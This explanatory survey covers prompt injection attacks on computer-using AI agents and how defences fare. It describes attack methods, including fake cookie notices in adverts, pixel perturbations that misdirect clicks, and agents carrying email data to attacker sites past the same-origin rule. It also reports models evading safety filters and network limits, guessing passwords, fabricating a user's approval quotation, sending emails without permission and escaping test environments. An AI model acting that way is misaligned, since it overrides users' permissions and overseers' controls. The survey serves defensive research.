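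This is difficult because the next step in computer use usually depends on what is on the screen. The planner does not know whether the browser is already open, whether a cookie notice covers the page or where a button is. Foerster and colleagues therefore have it write instructions for every situation it expects, using a routine they call observe, verify, act:

1. The perception model describes the current screen.
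2. A separate model call compares the description with a condition that the planner predicted, such as the presence of a cookie notice, and returns true or false.
3. The interpreter follows the branch written for that answer and carries out its click or typing.

The resulting programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the programs' steps are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt. The routine is essential to the design's usefulness. On one set of 60 tasks, it raised the number solved within three attempts from 11 to 35.

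The design guarantees control flow integrity, which means that the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, so nothing on a web page can add an action. In the earlier example of the false review, the attacker could not add an appointment booking to a plan for reading reviews.

The attacker can still influence where a planned click lands and which branch the interpreter follows, because both depend on the perception model's output. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The plan had a step for handling cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to a site the attacker controlled. In another, they altered an advert's pixels so that the perception model returned the wrong coordinates.

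One extra check used the page's underlying code, and another used a second model. The code check caught the fake notice in simple adverts, whose code contained the word "Advertisement", but missed it in a more flexible format. The second model had difficulty distinguishing fake notices from real ones, and the pixel attack evaded it even at its strictest setting. The original CaMeL could also apply security rules to the data passed to each tool, but such rules are hard to write for a click because its meaning depends on what is under it.

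Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the protection. With the protection, the agent solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt. Repeated attempts help less outside a test, because someone has to identify the successful one and a failed one may already have changed a file or sent a message.

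The reported improvement of up to 19% for smaller models also depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 29.0% of all OSWorld tasks within three attempts with the protection and 24.4% without it. On the 339 tasks that the benchmark can check automatically, it solved fewer in a single attempt with the protection (51) than without it (60). The design used 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent, or 6.6 times as many with the second model's check.

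### Correcting the agent's reasoning

*MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent see the whole screen and corrects its reasoning before it acts. Training the corrector required many examples of agents making dangerous decisions. Collecting these on real computers would be slow and risky, so the team built a simulated computer that exists only as text. A language model works out the effect of each action, and a structured record of files and windows keeps the simulation consistent so that, for example, a deleted file stays deleted.

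Another model judged each of the agent's thoughts in the simulation and rewrote the unsafe ones, for example by adding a step to check a file's contents before sharing it. The team then trained a small vision-language model on 24,383 examples, 39% of which needed no correction. In use, this model reads the screenshot, the agent's history and its latest thought, and supplies a safer thought where necessary. The agent then bases its action on the corrected thought.

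The table shows the share of test tasks with an unsafe result before and after the team added MirrorGuard. The last column comes from a separate set of 39 ordinary tasks.

| Agent | OS-Harm: unsafe | RiOSWorld: unsafe | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.5% → 2.7% | 62.9% → 7.7% | 3 of 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.9% → 0.9% | 63.7% → 8.4% | 0 of 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% → 2.9% | 59.3% → 6.3% | 1 of 39 |
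| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.5% → 0.0% | 47.2% → 14.5% | 3 of 39 |
| GUI-Owl | 30.0% → 6.4% | 57.1% → 19.2% | 3 of 39 |
| UI-TARS | 30.0% → 1.8% | 66.5% → 13.0% | 2 of 39 |

MirrorGuard wrongly refused 5% of ordinary tasks on average. GuardAgent, an earlier defence that ends the task when it detects a violation, refused 22% of them. With GuardAgent, UI-TARS still had an unsafe rate of 53.9% on RiOSWorld.

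The effect on ordinary work is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured it by counting refusals, because some agents completed so few ordinary tasks that a change in task success would have been hard to detect. A correction that confused or misdirected an agent would not count as a refusal. They also left out RiOSWorld's phishing websites and emails, which they considered unsuitable for a fair, repeatable test. In one remaining category, submitting files to the code-sharing site GitHub, two of the protected agents still had unsafe results in 41% of tasks.

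MirrorGuard covers some dangers that the CaMeL design does not. CaMeL's planner treats the user's request as trusted, so a malicious request leads to a malicious plan unless the planner refuses. MirrorGuard can correct an agent that is following a harmful request, but it must detect the harm each time and offers no guarantees. It also needs access to the agent's intermediate reasoning, which closed commercial products do not give outsiders.

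### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which researchers choose in advance and do not adapt to the defence. Adaptive attackers, who know of a defence and adjust to it, have defeated many published defences. A defence that stops most attacks in a fixed set could therefore fail much more often against a determined attacker.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) lists MELON among defences that allowed few fixed attacks to succeed but up to 50% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable, so 50% is not an estimate of the usual risk. Fixed attacks can also make a defence look effective when the model already resists them without it. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence,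 so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect.

Surviving an adaptive test is better evidence, but only if the attacker was competent. Shi and colleagues ran an automated search for attacks on PromptArmor, and the best ones succeeded 0.3% of the time. Against an unprotected agent, those attacks succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks the same search had developed without PromptArmor in place. The low success rate against PromptArmor may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a strong filter. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, reports a similar problem. In most of its adaptive tests, the search got no signal it could use to improve, and the paper does not count these results as evidence of robustness. MirrorGuard's own robustness check used a single fixed message assuring the corrector that the action was safe, and the unsafe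 rate rose from 6.7% to 10%.

CaMeL's guarantee against added actions does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. The extra checks against branch steering must recognise attacks, and they failed against ones designed to beat them.

Combining imperfect defences can help, because an attacker has to get past all of them. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. Two filters built on similar models will probably miss many of the same attacks, so it helps to combine defences that work differently. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary software that checked the model's answers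 before the user received them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Leaked secrets are easier to check for than malicious clicks, so a computer-using agent would also need other controls outside the model, such as limits on the sites and files it can reach.

Foerster and colleagues similarly argue that their design lets users inspect the plan before it runs and lets developers add browser restrictions around it. They also argue that branch steering gets harder as the attacker's goal becomes more specific. Hijacking a planned bank transfer would require several coordinated wrong answers from the perception model, while the fake cookie notice needed only one.

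## Released products: developers' figures, outside tests and attacks on the live web

Developers can test their products with the safeguards in place, and some publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests released with the model. Anthropic publishes the most detail on prompt injection. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 3 models. Anthropic had published injection test results for four settings: calls to other programs, coding, desktop use and browsing. OpenAI had published one score, for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published none. Most of the detailed figures therefore describe Claude, but this does not mean that Claude is the easiest agent to attack.

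### Browser, desktop and code

For its desktop and coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each one. In the browser tests, the attacker gets 10 tries per scenario.

The table covers three models. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Each cell gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them.

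| Model | Browser, 10 tries | Desktop, 200 tries | Coding, 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% → 0.8% | 78.6% → 57.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.5% → 0% | 7.1% → 7.1% | 32.5% → 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.1% → 0% | 14.3% → 14.3% | 77.5% → 45% |

Anthropic changed the tests between cards, so the columns do not show a trend over time. The browser test, for example, went from 389 scenarios to 129 and then 110. The differences between settings are more informative. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack, but attacks succeeded in most of the desktop scenarios, so a single injection score for the model would be misleading.

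The safeguards also differ between settings. In the desktop and coding tests of the two later models, they are probes that inspect what the agent has just read and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The browser tests of those models use auto mode, a stronger safeguard that combines the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. The zeros in the browser column depend on auto mode, and Anthropic reports no desktop results for it. On the desktop, the probes did not reduce the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

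Stricter safeguards are not always better for users. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.26% of scenarios with its older browser safeguards and in 0.77% with the updated ones. Anthropic preferred the updated version, which raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic and caused shorter delays.

### What 200 tries reveal

A single try against Opus 4.6 on the desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If every try had the same chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries would be:

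1 − (1 − 0.178)^200

If the tries were independent and had equal chances of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be practically 100%, since the chance of 200 failures would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. The observed figure was 78.6%, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's later desktop tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% corresponds to 11 of 14. If the February test had the same number, all 200 tries failed in each of three scenarios, and an average of about 23% succeeded in the other 11. Those three could still be vulnerable, since 200 independent tries would all fail about 37% of the time even if each had a 0.5% chance of success.

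A safeguard that stops many individual attacks may do much less against an attacker who keeps trying. The safeguards cut the success rate of a single try by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but the success rate over 200 tries fell only from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would be from 11 of 14 scenarios to 8.

Anthropic argues that real attackers are usually at a disadvantage compared with Shade, because they do not know how the target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, an attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. Anthropic's example is one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, where it can reach every agent that summarises them. If the email had a 0.1% chance of working on each agent, it would hijack an average of one agent in a thousand.

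### When the attacker improves

The results depend heavily on the attacker's skill. In an early version of the Shade test, desktop attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% of the time when the model reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic then obtained a stronger attacker from Gray Swan. Against the same model in the same mode, this attacker succeeded 28% of the time with a single try, and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 tries.

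Anthropic found a similar result for coding in September 2026, when it tested Opus 5 against Shade and a new version of Shade that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The success rate rose from 2.7% of attempts with the old version to 90.9% with the new one, which succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Probes reduced the rate to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, and it does not expect such rates in practice.

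These tests also showed that a safeguard against malicious users can weaken protection against outside attackers. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a filter meant to stop malicious users passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier for an outside attacker to hijack. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is, because the filter could have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Even so, customers who choose Fable 5.1 are also exposed to Opus 4.8's weaknesses.

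### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Gray Swan held public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents into stealing data, destroying files or making payments. It then selected attacks that worked on several models. These attacks are fixed, so the benchmark is mainly useful for comparing companies.

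In July 2026, the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the most resistant model from another company) and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic now reported a 4.8% chance of success against Opus 5, 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% against most other companies' models.

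The comparison is not perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection but reached the other models through public services that may have had such protections. This would tend to favour the other models, so it does not explain Claude's lead. The competitions introduce a more serious bias, because attacks written for one model work best on that model. Anthropic therefore left out models that had been targets.

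Fable 5.1 was still most vulnerable when operating a screen. With 15 tries, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time in desktop scenarios, 0.3% in coding and not at all in calls to other programs. The rate for the kind of agents that "JARVIS or Ultron?" covers is therefore higher than the low overall rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November.

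### Malicious users and agents that overstep

The system cards also cover users who ask an agent to do harm. In Anthropic's test of 112 computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse, Opus 5 refused 94% of the tasks. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, refused 86%. Progress against injection does not guarantee progress in refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Those refusal tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

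Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models, which gives some rare evidence of the survey's intrinsic threats, in which the agent causes trouble without an attacker. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, usually to finish what the user had asked for. In one rarer case, during an evaluation, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Fable 5.1 once needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written.

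A rate per response understates the rate per task. If 0.01% of responses contained such behaviour and the cases were spread evenly, about 1% of tasks with 100 responses would include at least one case. This is an upper estimate, because Anthropic gives 0.01% as a ceiling and the cases may cluster in a few tasks.

Training can cause this kind of behaviour. Anthropic found that some of the simulated computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and that the behaviour had spread to other computer tasks. The company removed the faulty tasks from later training. Prompting may not be enough to correct such behaviour. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without permission, such as sending emails, and Anthropic found that prompting reduced this in coding but not when the model operated a screen.

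Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes Claude models entering three organisations' real systems during tests. It appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Neither case fits the survey's definition of web hacking, which assumes a malicious user.

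### How an agent can undo the browser's main protection

The same-origin rule, a browser protection that predates agents, normally stops a script from one origin from reading content that belongs to another. A page's origin is its protocol, domain name and port number. The rule keeps a malicious page in one tab from reading the email open in another, so people can stay logged in to their bank while they visit unfamiliar sites.

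An agent can carry information across this boundary, because it reads pages and types into them as the user would:

1. The agent visits a page that contains a planted instruction.
2. It follows the instruction and opens the user's email, where the user is already logged in.
3. It copies a message and types it into a form on the attacker's site.

No script has read another site's data, so the browser has no violation to block. Each step looks like something a user might do. The attack works only if the agent can both reach private accounts and send information to a site the attacker controls, so removing either ability would stop it. A developer could, for example, have the agent read unfamiliar sites in a separate session with no logged-in accounts. The agent could then no longer do tasks that involve both an unfamiliar site and a private account, such as comparing an offer on a website with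 a quotation in the user's email.

In 2026, University of Washington researchers examined seven agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent, and reported problems in four. This count can show that a weakness has reached software people use, but unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

### Attempts on the live web

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported that attackers had hidden instructions for AI agents in live web pages.

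Finding such a page proves that someone made an attempt. A user is harmed only if an agent visits the page, reads the hidden text, follows it and completes the attacker's task, and the product's safeguards fail to catch it. Someone who scans the web can count these pages, but would need records from the agents or their users to count victims. Some hidden text may have a milder purpose, such as getting a shopping assistant to recommend a product.

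Developers' tests start further along this chain. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the agent always sees the attack. As with WASP, a user's risk therefore also depends on how likely the agent is to encounter an attack. As a hypothetical illustration, if one page in 100,000 contained an attack and 1% of attacks succeeded, an agent that read 1,000 pages a week would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being hijacked that week. Among a million such users, about 100 agents would be hijacked every week.

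### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts that statement with Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The two are compatible because OpenAI meant all possible attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, while Anthropic tested a limited set.

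Opus 5 in auto mode could still be vulnerable to some attacks of this kind despite its score of zero. If it were vulnerable in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still produce no successful attacks about 5% of the time. The test therefore cannot rule out a rate of one or two percent. The scenarios were also not a random sample of what attackers do.

The attacks were also not designed to beat the newest defences. Anthropic says those in the September browser test were developed against Opus 4.7 and then applied to later models. In auto mode, no attacks succeeded against any model tested except Fable 5, where one succeeded after a request had passed to Opus 4.8. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 tries per scenario. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. That result and the jump in successful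 coding attacks on Opus 5 are reasons to expect that a browser attacker who studied auto mode would sometimes succeed.

Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is more resistant than before to attacks from web pages and tools, but less resistant to attacks in text that users paste in themselves. These count as direct prompt injection, although the user may have copied the instructions from a page or an email without noticing. A test that only puts attacks in content the agent reads for itself would not detect this weakness.
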